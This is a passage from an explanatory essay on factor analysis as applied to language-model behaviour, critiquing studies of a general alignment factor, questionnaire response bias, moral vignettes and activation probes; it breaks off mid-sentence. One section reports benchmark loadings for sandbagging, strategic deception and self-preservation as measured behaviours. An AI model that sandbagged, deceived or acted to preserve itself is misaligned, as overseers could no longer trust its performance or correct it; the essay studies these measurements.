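Principal component analysis produces similar-looking output, and researchers often call it factor analysis, but it has no error term. It finds the weighted sum of the columns with the largest variance, then the weighted sum with the next largest variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A component summarises all the variance in the columns, including noise, whereas a factor is supposed to explain only the variance they share.

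If four items all correlate at 0.3, for example, each has a loading of 0.55 on a single factor but 0.69 on the first principal component. If the items don't correlate at all, factor analysis gives loadings of zero, while the first component still accounts for at least a quarter of the variance. The difference shrinks as the number of items grows. With 37 items that all correlate at 0.54, the loadings are 0.73 and 0.74.

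### Choosing the number of factors

Most methods for choosing the number of factors use the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of the components. Each standardised item has a variance of one, so the eigenvalues for p items add up to p. The simplest rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, because such a component has more variance than a single item. Another method uses a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The researcher keeps the components before the elbow, where the steep drop ends.

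The eigenvalue rule works badly when there are few respondents. The correlation matrix of a dataset with 24 rows and 37 columns has at most 23 non-zero eigenvalues. These add up to 37, so they average at least 1.6, and many exceed one even if the data are pure noise.

Horn's parallel analysis corrects for this by generating many random matrices of the same shape and calculating their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than a threshold, usually the average or 95th percentile of the corresponding random eigenvalues. For n rows and p columns, the largest random eigenvalue is roughly (1 + √(p/(n − 1)))². With 24 rows and 37 columns, this is about 5.1, or 14% of the total variance. The threshold falls as the number of rows grows, so the same correlations can support more factors in a larger sample.

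### A general factor of alignment

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, conclude that a single factor underlies many kinds of good behaviour in language models. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios, grouped into 37 behaviours. Some of these behaviours are moral in the ordinary sense, such as honesty and not manipulating users, but others are not, such as resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Many scenarios involved several turns of conversation, conflicting instructions or simulated tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each response from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary), and its scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on a sample of 50 scenarios.

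Petrova and Burden excluded 27 scenarios on which all 24 models received the same score. This probably made no difference to the correlations, because removing such scenarios shifts and rescales a behaviour's averages in the same way for every model, which doesn't affect correlations.

They then ran a principal component analysis on the averages. Behaviours correlated positively in 95.3% of pairs, with a mean correlation of 0.54. The first component accounted for 60.2% of the variance and the second for 7.8%. Only the first component had an eigenvalue above the 95th percentile for random data (22.28, against a threshold of 5.34). Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of items ranks respondents, was 0.978.

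This looks like several pieces of evidence for one factor, but most of it follows from the mean correlation. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance that any weighted sum of the items can have, if the squared weights add up to 1. One such sum gives every item a weight of 1/√p. Its variance is the sum of all entries in the correlation matrix divided by p. The matrix has p ones on the diagonal and p(p − 1) other entries with a mean of r, so the variance is

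(p + p(p − 1)r) / p = 1 + (p − 1)r

The first component's variance must be at least as large, so its share of the total is at least

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

With 37 behaviours and a mean correlation of 0.54, the bound is 55%. The reported 60.2% is therefore only five points above the minimum possible for data with this mean correlation. Alpha adds even less information, because for standardised items it depends only on the number of items, p, and their mean correlation, r. The formula pr / (1 + (p − 1)r) gives 0.977 here, almost exactly the reported value.

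A high mean correlation doesn't require a single factor. Suppose 36 behaviours fall into two groups of 18, with correlations of 0.65 within each group and 0.5 between groups. One factor can't reproduce this pattern, but two factors that correlate at 0.77 reproduce it exactly. The first component still accounts for 58% of the variance and the second for 8%, and alpha is 0.98. These figures are very close to those Petrova and Burden report.

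Parallel analysis doesn't settle the matter either. It shows convincingly that the behaviours are correlated, since the first component explains 60% of the variance and would explain only about 14% in pure noise. But it can miss later factors when the first one is strong. Here the first component leaves only 40% of the variance, but the threshold of 5.34 comes from random matrices that still have all of theirs. Scaling the threshold to the remaining variance lowers it to about 2.1, which is below the second eigenvalue of about 2.9. This correction is rough, because behaviours that barely depend on the first component keep most of their variance, but it means a second factor is still possible.

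The positive loadings on the first component ranged from 0.23 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) to 0.96 for strategic deception. The only negative loading was −0.113, for self-preservation, so the component accounts for only about 1% of the variance in self-preservation. "Unrelated" is therefore a better description than "opposed", although Petrova and Burden suggest that self-preservation may be opposed to general alignment. The direction is also unclear. They take the negative loading to mean that better-aligned models preserve themselves less, but if a score of 5 means exemplary behaviour here too, it would mean that better-aligned models do slightly worse on the self-preservation scenarios.

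Petrova and Burden also checked whether the general factor is just capability. For the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the factor's correlation with the index was 0.72. They conclude that capability explains about 52% of the factor's variance and leaves nearly half unexplained. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the share explained could be from 16% to 78%. Some of the unexplained variance will also be measurement noise.

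The main limitation is that the study has only 24 models for 37 behaviours, so the researchers estimated 666 pairwise correlations from 24 rows of data. The correlation matrix therefore has at least 14 zero eigenvalues and no inverse, so they couldn't compute the usual tests of whether data are suitable for factor analysis. They acknowledge that the factor structure may be unstable and that behaviours may correlate because developers train for all of them at once.

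### Rotation and the bifactor model

Even with the number of factors fixed, the data don't determine the loadings. Multiplying the factors by any invertible matrix and adjusting the loadings to compensate leaves the implied correlations unchanged. Choosing among these equivalent solutions is called rotation. Varimax, a common method, keeps the factors uncorrelated and favors loadings that are either large or close to zero. Oblique methods such as oblimin favor similar loadings but let the factors correlate.

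The two groups of 18 behaviours show how much rotation can change the interpretation. Each row of the table reproduces the same correlations exactly.

| Description | Loadings in group A | Loadings in group B | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0.76 and 0.27 | 0.76 and −0.27 | 0 |
| Varimax | 0.73 and 0.34 | 0.34 and 0.73 | 0 |
| Oblique | 0.81 and 0 | 0 and 0.81 | 0.77 |
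| Bifactor | 0.71 general, 0.39 specific to A | 0.71 general, 0.39 specific to B | 0 |

The unrotated solution has a general factor and a second factor that contrasts the groups. An oblique rotation replaces these with two closely related factors. A researcher could publish either solution as the structure of alignment, and no test on these correlations could distinguish between them.

The last row is a bifactor model, in which each item depends on one general factor and one specific factor:

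xᵢ = gᵢG + sᵢS + eᵢ

G is the general factor, S is the specific factor for the item's group, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Researchers can use this factor model to estimate how much of the shared variance is general, instead of choosing between one factor and several. In the example, the general factor accounts for 77% of the variance that an item shares with others. It accounts for more of the variance in the total score across all 36 behaviours, about 86%, because the specific factors partly average out. One dimension is therefore nearly enough to predict a language model's overall score, but not to predict how its scores on groups A and B will differ.

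With more groups of items, a general factor restricts how the groups can correlate, which makes the bifactor model easier to test. But the bifactor model has more free parameters than a model in which each item depends on one factor, so a better fit alone is weak evidence for it. The general factor also may not reflect moral judgement, since response style can make answers to all items rise and fall together.

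### Confirmatory analysis

The methods so far are exploratory, since any item may load on any factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items load on which factors, sets the other loadings to zero, and checks how well the implied correlations match the observed ones.

A chi-square test (χ²) asks whether the match is exact apart from sampling error. Large samples nearly always fail it, so researchers also use fit indices. The root mean square error of approximation measures misfit per degree of freedom:

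RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df(N − 1)))

The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters, and N is the number of respondents. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline in which no items correlate:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df)model / (χ² − df)baseline

The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical size of the differences between the observed correlations and those implied by the model. Low values of RMSEA and SRMR indicate a good fit, as do values of CFI close to 1.

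*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) applied these indices to answers from a questionnaire about study habits and motivation. The items aren't moral, but the study shows how much the apparent structure depends on which language model produces the answers. Five models each simulated 1,000 students rating 44 statements such as "I expect to do very well in this class". Studies of real students mostly support four or five factors.

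Parallel analysis gave four factors for Gemini 2 Flash, five for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, six for GPT-4o, and seven for LLaMA 3.1-8B. Although Claude and Mistral had the same number of factors, their loadings differed. Claude's items loaded mostly on distinct factors, and items with reversed wording loaded in the opposite direction, as expected. Mistral's loadings were more diffuse, and its reversed items did not group with the constructs they belong to.

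The confirmatory models fitted none of the five data sets. The five-factor model has 98 parameters for the 990 variances and covariances of 44 items, which leaves 892 degrees of freedom. Vogelsmeier and colleagues called a fit adequate if it met at least two of four criteria: a non-significant chi-square, a CFI above 0.90, an RMSEA below 0.05 and an SRMR below 0.08. The five-factor model met only the SRMR criterion for Gemini, GPT-4o and LLaMA, and met none for Claude and Mistral. The four-factor model did no better.

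These verdicts depend on the thresholds. For GPT-4o, the RMSEA and SRMR were both 0.07. Some researchers accept an RMSEA of up to 0.08, and by that standard the factor model would have met two criteria and counted as adequate for GPT-4o's answers. But the CFI was only 0.83, so a sizeable part of the correlations would still have been unexplained.

Rejecting a five-factor model doesn't support a one-factor model. A confirmatory model can fail because it has the wrong number of factors, or because it has the right number but a few items depend on more than one. Exploratory structural equation modelling allows for the second possibility by letting every item load on every factor, as in exploratory analysis, while still providing the fit indices of confirmatory analysis.

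### A questionnaire written for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) has the largest set of items. Earlier studies mostly gave language models personality questionnaires designed for people. Contreras instead wrote 240 statements about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and asked 25 models from 17 developers how well each statement described them. Some statements concern honesty or harm, but most have little to do with morality. Each model rated each statement 30 times, in separate conversations at a temperature of 1.

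Contreras used the first 15 runs to explore the structure and the other 15 to confirm it. The exploratory matrix had 375 rows, one for each model in each run. Contreras had preregistered parallel analysis as the main rule for choosing the number of factors, which gave 19. Most of these had few items with high loadings and were hard to interpret, so Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and kept five: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Together they account for 31% of the variance in the 240 statements.

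Contreras attributes most of the 19 factors to the way the items were written and answered, but the structure of the matrix could also explain them. The 375 rows come from only 25 models, and separate runs of the same model add no correlations, so there can be at most 24 factors. In the parallel analysis, the largest eigenvalue of the random matrices is about 3.2 if they have 375 independent rows and about 17 if they have 25. Treating the runs as separate respondents would therefore set the threshold far too low, and almost any difference between models could count as a factor.

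Contreras kept 100 of the statements and fitted the five factors to the second half of the runs. The preregistered criteria required an RMSEA below 0.08 and a CFI above 0.90. The confirmatory model's RMSEA of 0.079 just met the criterion, but its CFI was only 0.528. Together, these figures imply that even the baseline model, which has no correlations, would have an RMSEA of about 0.11, so 0.079 is only a modest improvement. Exploratory structural equation modelling raised the CFI only to 0.646. Contreras notes that the CFI tends to fall as the number of items per factor rises. With only the six best items for each factor, it was 0.813, which is still below the criterion.

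Because of the poor fit, Contreras relies on replication. Tucker's congruence coefficient measures the similarity of two factors as the cosine of the angle between their loading vectors, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same if the coefficient is at least 0.95. All five factors had coefficients of at least 0.957 across the two halves. When Contreras averaged each model's runs into a single row, the resulting factors had coefficients of at least 0.990 with the original ones.

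Contreras treats the match after averaging as the strongest safeguard against overfitting, but it's fairly weak. The covariances between items in the full matrix come almost entirely from differences between models, so averaging leaves them nearly unchanged. Both checks also use the same 25 models, so neither shows whether other models would produce the same factors.

Leaving out one developer at a time is more informative. In a typical case, even the factor that changed most had a congruence of 0.981 with the original. But leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered the verbosity factor's congruence to 0.611, so that factor depends heavily on them.

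Even stable factors in self-descriptions may be poor predictors of behaviour. Contreras had people rate how the same models responded to ordinary requests, and these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. A language model that describes itself as guarded is no more likely to seem guarded to people. A factor analysis of agreement with moral statements could have the same problem.

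### Factors that include moral reasoning

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured traits closer to morality. They made 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three base models, using system prompts, example answers, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to push each version towards a particular trait. They then measured how the other traits changed. Each row of their matrix is one altered version, and the 19 columns are traits, including deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical reasoning, narcissism, sycophancy and risk-taking. Another language model judged how strongly each response showed a trait.

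Parallel analysis gave three factors for two of the base models and four for the other. Hunter and colleagues kept three for each:

- **Self-importance and risk:** narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking have the highest loadings.
- **Care:** agreeableness and caring about the user have high positive loadings, and punitiveness has a negative one.
- **Honesty and rules:** honesty-humility, cooperation and deontological reasoning have the highest loadings.

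The factor names above are only summaries of the loadings. Deontological reasoning loads 0.75 on honesty and rules, virtue-ethical reasoning loads 0.50 on care, and utilitarian reasoning loads no more strongly than −0.29 on any of the three factors. In these data, the three kinds of moral reasoning don't lie along one dimension. But reinforcement learning failed to make any of the base models noticeably more utilitarian, so there were fewer versions in which to measure what changes along with utilitarian reasoning.

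The factors were similar across the three base models, with an absolute congruence of at least 0.92, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.58 for shuffled data. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't noise, but it may partly come from the training examples. The base models learned each trait from the same demonstrations, and Hunter and colleagues note that a demonstration of one trait usually contains hints of others. If the examples of cooperation also sounded honest, the two traits would rise together in all three models.

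The choice of questions and the number of rows also affect the number of factors. Hunter and colleagues removed questions whose answers also scored on several unintended traits, which probably lowered the correlations between traits and made separate factors more likely. When they used only the versions that had learned more of a trait through supervised fine-tuning, 14 to 18 per base model, parallel analysis supported just one or two factors. With 19 traits, the largest eigenvalue from random data is about 4.5 for 16 rows and about 2.2 for 80, so a smaller sample can make the structure look simpler than it is.

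Unlike Petrova and Burden's factors, these describe which traits change together when someone alters a model. Two traits could change together in training and still be unrelated across released models, if companies train for one and against the other.

### Ratings of moral vignettes

The most relevant evidence on purely moral items is the vignette study by Kirgis, in which 21 language models rated how wrong various acts are. Kirgis used principal component analysis to plot the models in two dimensions. Ratings of disloyalty contribute most to the first component, and OpenAI's models, except GPT-3.5 Turbo, cluster at one end of it. The second component contrasts models that put more weight on sanctity with models that put more weight on fairness and liberty.

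Kirgis's plot has two axes, so it would show two dimensions whatever the data were like, and it can't by itself establish that there are at least two moral dimensions. Kirgis didn't test how many components exceed what noise would produce, or report how much of the variance the two components account for. With 21 rows and 116 columns, noise alone would give a first component that accounts for about 10% of the variance. The size of the matrix is also uncertain, since the main text describes 21 models and 116 vignettes, while the appendix describes 16 sets of responses to 100 questions.

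Kirgis centred the ratings before the analysis but doesn't mention standardising them. Without standardisation, vignettes on which the models differ more have more influence on the components. Loyalty may dominate the first component simply because ratings of disloyalty vary the most, even if they don't correlate especially strongly with the other ratings.

The correlations between foundations are more useful for deciding between one dimension and several. Kirgis calculated each model's average rating for each foundation and compared how the models ranked on these averages. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated most strongly with one another, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts for the binding group. Care and fairness correlated only weakly, although the theory also groups them together, while care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority. The correlations between loyalty and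 fairness and between sanctity and liberty were also weak.

A single strong factor would make all of these correlations high, and two factors matching the individualizing and binding groups would place care and fairness on the same factor. The results fit neither pattern well, but with 21 models from six companies, each correlation is very imprecise. If the true correlation between two foundations were 0.5, samples of 21 independent models would typically give correlations between about 0.1 and 0.8, so one factor could look like several.

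## Whether a common factor is about morality

Even if one factor explained every correlation in a table of moral ratings, it might not be a moral factor. Some language models agree with almost any statement, some choose whichever answer sounds most admirable, and some readily claim feelings that others deny having. Each of these tendencies can produce a factor because it affects many answers. General capability can too, and it had a correlation of 0.72 with Petrova and Burden's alignment factor. Such a factor will reappear with new items and new runs, but it doesn't measure how models weigh welfare against honesty or loyalty.

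### A statement and its reverse

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the item's content. The best known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in human surveys, and notes that the first study to look for it in language models found no consistent pattern.

Suppose a researcher asks six models to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that it is sometimes right to kill one person to save five, and how strongly they agree that it is never right. Models A, B and C have different moral views and no response style. Models D, E and F are all neutral on the question but differ in how readily they agree with statements in general.

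| Language model | "Sometimes right" | "Never right" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 3 | 3 |
| F | 4 | 4 |

The two columns have a correlation of −1 among A, B and C, and of +1 among D, E and F, but the first column is 2, 3, 4 in both groups. So if every statement in a questionnaire points the same way, a difference in moral views looks the same as a difference in readiness to agree.

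Psychologists therefore include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write each answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + e

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on the trait, b is the response bias and e is noise. The keying, k, is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The covariance between respondents' forward and reverse averages is then

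σ²(b) − σ²(θ),

the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. It is positive if respondents differ more in bias than in the trait, and negative if they differ more in the trait.

A covariance of zero can mean that the two variances are equal. In that case, forward items correlate with one another, as do reversed items, but the two sets are uncorrelated. A factor analysis would find one factor for each direction of wording, which a researcher could easily mistake for two moral dimensions.

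None of the 30 items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is reverse-keyed, so its scores can't separate moral concern from a tendency to give high numbers. The vignettes Kirgis used have a similar problem, because a model with that tendency will rate every act as very wrong. One check is to also ask how acceptable each act is. A model that tends to give high numbers will rate the acts as both very wrong and very acceptable, whereas a harsh model will give high ratings for wrongness and low ones for acceptability. Harshness could also produce a single factor, but that factor would be about moral judgement.

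### How much of the variation is bias

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 language models a 300-item personality inventory with roughly equal numbers of forward and reversed items, asking each item in a fresh context. They compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people. For the five personality traits, the correlations between average answers to forward and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Five models gave the same number for every item, but leaving them out only lowered the models' correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74.

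They also estimated each respondent's trait and bias separately. The trait, measured from the midpoint, is half the difference between the forward and reverse averages, and the bias is half the sum of those averages, minus the midpoint. Bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

These percentages add no evidence beyond the correlations between the forward and reverse averages. When the two averages vary by similar amounts, the share due to bias is close to (1 + r)/2, where r is their correlation. Correlations of 0.61 and 0.81 give 81% and 90%.

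Bias can also make an unreliable questionnaire look reliable. Suppose bias alone creates correlations of 0.5 between items with the same keying. A questionnaire with 20 forward items would have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.95. If half of the items were reversed and recoded as usual, the average correlation would be −0.03 and alpha would be negative. Across the full set of 29 instruments, which also includes measures of risk attitudes and behavioural tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the share of items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions almost entirely predicted apparent reliability. They could also manufacture a psychological profile for a model by choosing which items to include.

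More capable models had less bias, but the difference was modest. Among the 46 open-weight models (1 to 70 billion parameters), the correlation between bias and the logarithm of size was only −0.14 to −0.25, and not significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, though their forward and reverse averages still tended to correlate positively.

None of these instruments measures moral judgement, so bias may account for a different share of the variation in moral answers. Some of what the formula counts as bias may also depend on content. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are opposites for a person, but a language model that denies having feelings might reject both. It would then appear biased towards disagreement, even if it answered opposite statements about killing consistently. Huang's paired questions avoid this problem because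 they ask whether a model approves of an action and whether it opposes that action, and neither question asks the model to claim an experience.

### A first factor made of reversed items

One factor in the personality study by Peereboom and colleagues may come from wording. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. They put the items together in one prompt, collected 401 runs from each model, and compared the results with answers from 365 people.

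The expected six-factor model fitted the human answers to the personality questionnaire only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it produced correlations greater than 1 between factors, which is impossible, and for GPT-4 the estimation didn't converge. Exploratory analysis then gave five factors for GPT-3.5 Turbo and seven for GPT-4. For both language models, the first factor consisted almost solely of reverse-scored items. A pattern like this would arise if the runs differed in how readily they agreed with items as well as in something related to content.

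For each run, Peereboom and colleagues drew a temperature between 0 and 1 at random, so temperature could have created some of the correlations. To check this, they collected 401 more runs at each of ten fixed temperatures and still found no sensible factors, so the random draw can't be the only reason for the arbitrary structure. But it may have made other results look better than they were. The correlation between GPT-4's scores for honesty and humility and its scores for the dark traits was negative, as expected, at about −0.23. Varying the temperature could also produce a negative correlation, by moving high honesty scores down and low dark-trait scores up towards the middle of the scale.

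Peereboom and colleagues suggest that language models may not have these personality traits at all. The evidence doesn't show this, because repeated runs of one model may all have the same level of a trait. They acknowledge that the analysis would not work if a language model is more like an individual than a population.

### A component shared by 45 questionnaires

Using different models as respondents avoids this difficulty. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values, well-being and other topics. Each request contained one item, and all models ran at their default temperature of 1.

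They first reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. They weighted the items by the first factor of a factor analysis if there were more models with complete answers than items, and by the first principal component otherwise. This gave a table with 50 rows and 45 columns. The first principal component of this table accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Noise alone would give a first component of about 9%, so the first two appear to be real.

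The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, not in individual answers. Plisiecki and colleagues had kept only the first factor of each questionnaire, which discarded much of the noise and any further dimensions within each one. For the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, parallel analysis supported two factors, and the first accounted for 23.5% of the variance in the items. The main analysis left out the second factor, so that analysis can't show whether moral answers have one dimension.

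Their set also included the Gavagai questionnaire, whose statements are about a nonsense word. It too had two factors, and the first accounted for 27.9% of the variance, so a questionnaire can evidently have a sizeable first factor without measuring anything. The percentages for the two questionnaires aren't strictly comparable, because the Gavagai questionnaire has eight items and the version of the moral one they used has 32.

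To interpret the shared component, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated how strongly each item correlated with it. They then predicted these correlations from the items' text using word embeddings, which represent word meanings as lists of numbers. Higher predicted correlations went with words for bodily symptoms and emotional distress, such as "dizziness" and "grief". But the embeddings explained only 6.9% of the variance in the correlations, and the researchers calculated this figure on the same items they used to fit the prediction.

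A second test compared two prompts. The neutral prompt didn't specify who was answering, while the other told the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. If models differ in how readily they claim experiences, they should disagree less when they describe someone else's. The typical variance between models fell by about 61% under the human prompt. The items with the largest drops included inner speech and empathy, but also persistence and the importance of dressing well.

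Plisiecki and colleagues then scored each model on its neutral answers, giving the most weight to the items on which disagreement fell most. These scores correlated at 0.864 with the shared component. The correlation is high, but some agreement is expected because both sets of scores come from the same answers.

Three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. For 289 of these items, there were enough data to compare the ratings with the item's correlation with the component. After adjusting for the other properties, items about inner life had more positive correlations (standardised coefficient 0.23), and items that would make a person look good had more negative ones (−0.41). The other four coefficients were indistinguishable from zero.

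Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in items' correlations with the component, not 22.1% of the differences between models. Plisiecki and colleagues therefore offer only a partial interpretation of the component, as reflecting both a willingness to claim experiences and socially desirable responding. They add that endorsing a statement about an experience isn't evidence of having it.

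A tendency to agree could also be involved. It would raise the correlations of all items by similar amounts, so a regression that explains differences between items would miss it. Models that score high on the component give low numbers to the ten items with the most negative correlations, which would be evidence against this explanation if low numbers meant disagreement. But seven of the ten come from the BIS/BAS scales, which usually code "very true for me" as 1 and "very false for me" as 4. If Plisiecki and colleagues kept this coding, the high-scoring models were agreeing with those seven items too.

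Social desirability is harder to separate from morality than from most other topics. A model that endorses every admirable statement will score high on care, fairness and loyalty, whether or not it would put any of them first in a difficult case.

### Questionnaire scores and moral advice

One way to test whether a score reflects moral values is to check whether it predicts what models do in another setting. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 17 language models and tested its consistency and validity.

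Changing the final punctuation mark of the prompt usually had little effect, but reversing the order of the answer options left only 40% to 72% of a model's answers unchanged. The order of the options has no bearing on morality, so much of the variation in these scores probably comes from the format.

Scores on different questionnaires correlated in the expected directions. Models that put more weight on authority scored higher on benevolent sexism, which portrays women as pure and in need of men's protection (r = 0.43). Models that put more weight on fairness scored lower on hostile sexism (r = −0.37). The positive correlation could also come from a tendency to agree with statements on both questionnaires, and the negative one from a tendency to give socially desirable answers. With only 17 models, both results are also compatible with a true correlation of zero.

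Jung and colleagues then asked the models for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague who is underperforming. They used GPT-4o to label whether the advice favoured the relevant foundation, and its labels matched human judgements for 88 of 100 sampled answers. For all five foundations, the questionnaire scores had negative or only weakly positive correlations with the advice.

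This is a poor result for the questionnaire, but the dilemmas may partly explain it. In one purity dilemma, for example, confronting a friend about her body odour counts as the choice in favour of purity, but a model could recommend this on grounds of honesty or concern for the friend. The models also gave similar advice. They favoured authority in 23% to 34% of the authority dilemmas, and differences this small are hard to predict. The comparison included only 16 models, so the correlations are very imprecise.

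Still, other studies have found similar gaps. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which value questionnaires and free-text responses to concrete situations had a median rank correlation of 0.04. It also cites correlations below 0.3 between the values researchers elicited from models and the models' behaviour in a donation task. Until a moral questionnaire predicts such behaviour, a factor in its scores is best treated as a description of how models fill in questionnaires.

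### Moral, grammatical and economic goodness

A factor can also be evaluative without being moral. A donation, a sentence and a watch can all be good in different ways, and a language model might partly confuse these kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested for this with 17 descriptions of actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that moral and grammatical quality varied independently across the 68 sentences. People's ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

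Several language models mixed up morality and grammar. The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects. The effect appeared mainly in open-weight models, including large ones such as Qwen2.5 72B, which had a correlation of 0.39.

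The confusion mostly affected the grammar ratings, which depended on both grammar and morality. The moral ratings closely followed human moral ratings and did not depend on grammar, so a researcher who looked only at these models' moral ratings would not notice the problem.

Cho and colleagues considered whether immoral and ungrammatical sentences might both get low ratings because they are unusual. They rewrote the sentences so that the model could predict them about equally well at different levels of grammaticality. The correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40.

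A second set of 68 sentences included irrelevant objects, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings but only at 0.24 with the object's price. Some proprietary models showed the effect too, including GPT-5.4 nano, whose two kinds of rating correlated at 0.46. But this test is less clear than the one on grammar, because the models rated whole sentences. A water project, for example, has economic value of its own, so a high economic rating may reflect that value rather than a confusion between morality and price.

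These correlations are computed across sentences within one model, so they are evidence about what that model responds to, not about how models differ. If a researcher collected several kinds of rating from such a model and treated the sentences as rows, the analysis could produce a factor that covers moral, grammatical and economic quality. With only the moral ratings, the researcher could not tell how general the factor was.

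### Evidence from internal activations

With open-weight models, researchers can run a check that doesn't rely on the models' answers. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cho and colleagues subtracted the average activations for 48 harmful actions from the average for 48 virtuous ones to get a "morality" direction. They found directions for grammar and economic value in the same way, then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction.

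In Qwen2.5 7B, sentences' positions along the morality and grammar directions had a correlation of up to 0.75, even though their morality and grammaticality varied independently. As with the ratings, morality affected the position on the grammar direction, but grammar had no significant effect on the position on the morality direction. Intervening on the morality direction while the model ran reduced the confusion in its ratings, which suggests that the direction contributes to that confusion. The intervention was quite drastic, though, because it reversed each activation's component along the direction. This was used because removing the component didn't give reliable results in validation tests.

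Researchers can use the same approach to ask whether a model represents different moral foundations separately. They train one probe for each foundation, where a probe is a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space that best separates, say, violations of loyalty from other texts. Suppose they train six probes, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, and every pair of directions has a cosine of 0.4. The average of the six directions then accounts for a share of

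(1 + 5 × 0.4) / 6 = 50%

of their total squared length, and the other five dimensions account for 10% each. One could describe this result either as six distinct foundations or as one dominant moral dimension, and both descriptions would be accurate.

The part that the six probe directions share may not be about morality. If every probe is trained to separate violations from neutral sentences, all six directions can reflect whatever violations have in common, such as unpleasantness. Training each probe to separate one kind of violation from the other five would remove much of this effect.

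Counting the directions doesn't show how many moral dimensions a model has. Six probes can span at most six dimensions, however many considerations the model distinguishes, and they will almost always span all six. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so probes trained on arbitrary labels could also produce six distinct dimensions. A fairer test is whether the probes classify new texts correctly, and whether each does better on its own foundation than on the others.

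Clustering avoids the limit set by the labels. An algorithm groups scenarios by the similarity of their activations, without using the foundation labels, and the researcher then checks how well the groups match the foundations. The match can be weak even when the probes work perfectly, because clustering picks out the largest differences between texts, which may be in topic or length, while a probe can find a small difference that hardly affects the overall distances. A weak match would therefore mean that the activations differ mainly in other ways, but the model might still distinguish the foundations.

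A direction that separates foundations may also have little influence on judgements. Didenko and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who compared the weight that probes assigned to a value with the model's ratings of corresponding actions. The correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and several were negative or not significant.

### Controls for a moral factor

Different explanations of a common factor make different predictions, so a study needs several controls before it can call the factor moral.

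| Alternative explanation | Control | Expected result if the factor is moral |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with any statement | Include the reverse of each statement | Opposite loadings on a statement and its reverse |
| Preference for a number or position | Use both orders of the answer options | The same loadings in both orders |
| Willingness to claim experiences | Ask about other people's actions instead of the model's own feelings | The factor remains |
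| Social desirability | Offer choices between equally admirable options | The factor predicts which option a model chooses |
| General sense of good and bad | Add ratings of grammar and price | Weak loadings on these ratings |
| Capability | Measure performance on non-moral tasks | Moral items still correlate after adjustment |

Asking a model to choose between two options removes the effect of its tendency to agree, but introduces other biases. Didenko and colleagues report a study in which GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time. They also describe an experiment in which, for GPT-4, swapping the order of the options led to 62.5% agreement with human judgements, compared with 60.9% for repeating the same question at equal cost.

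Statistical adjustment helps only if the researcher can measure the alternative explanation well. Suppose two moral items have a correlation of 0.5 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with readiness to agree. The correlation that remains after adjustment is

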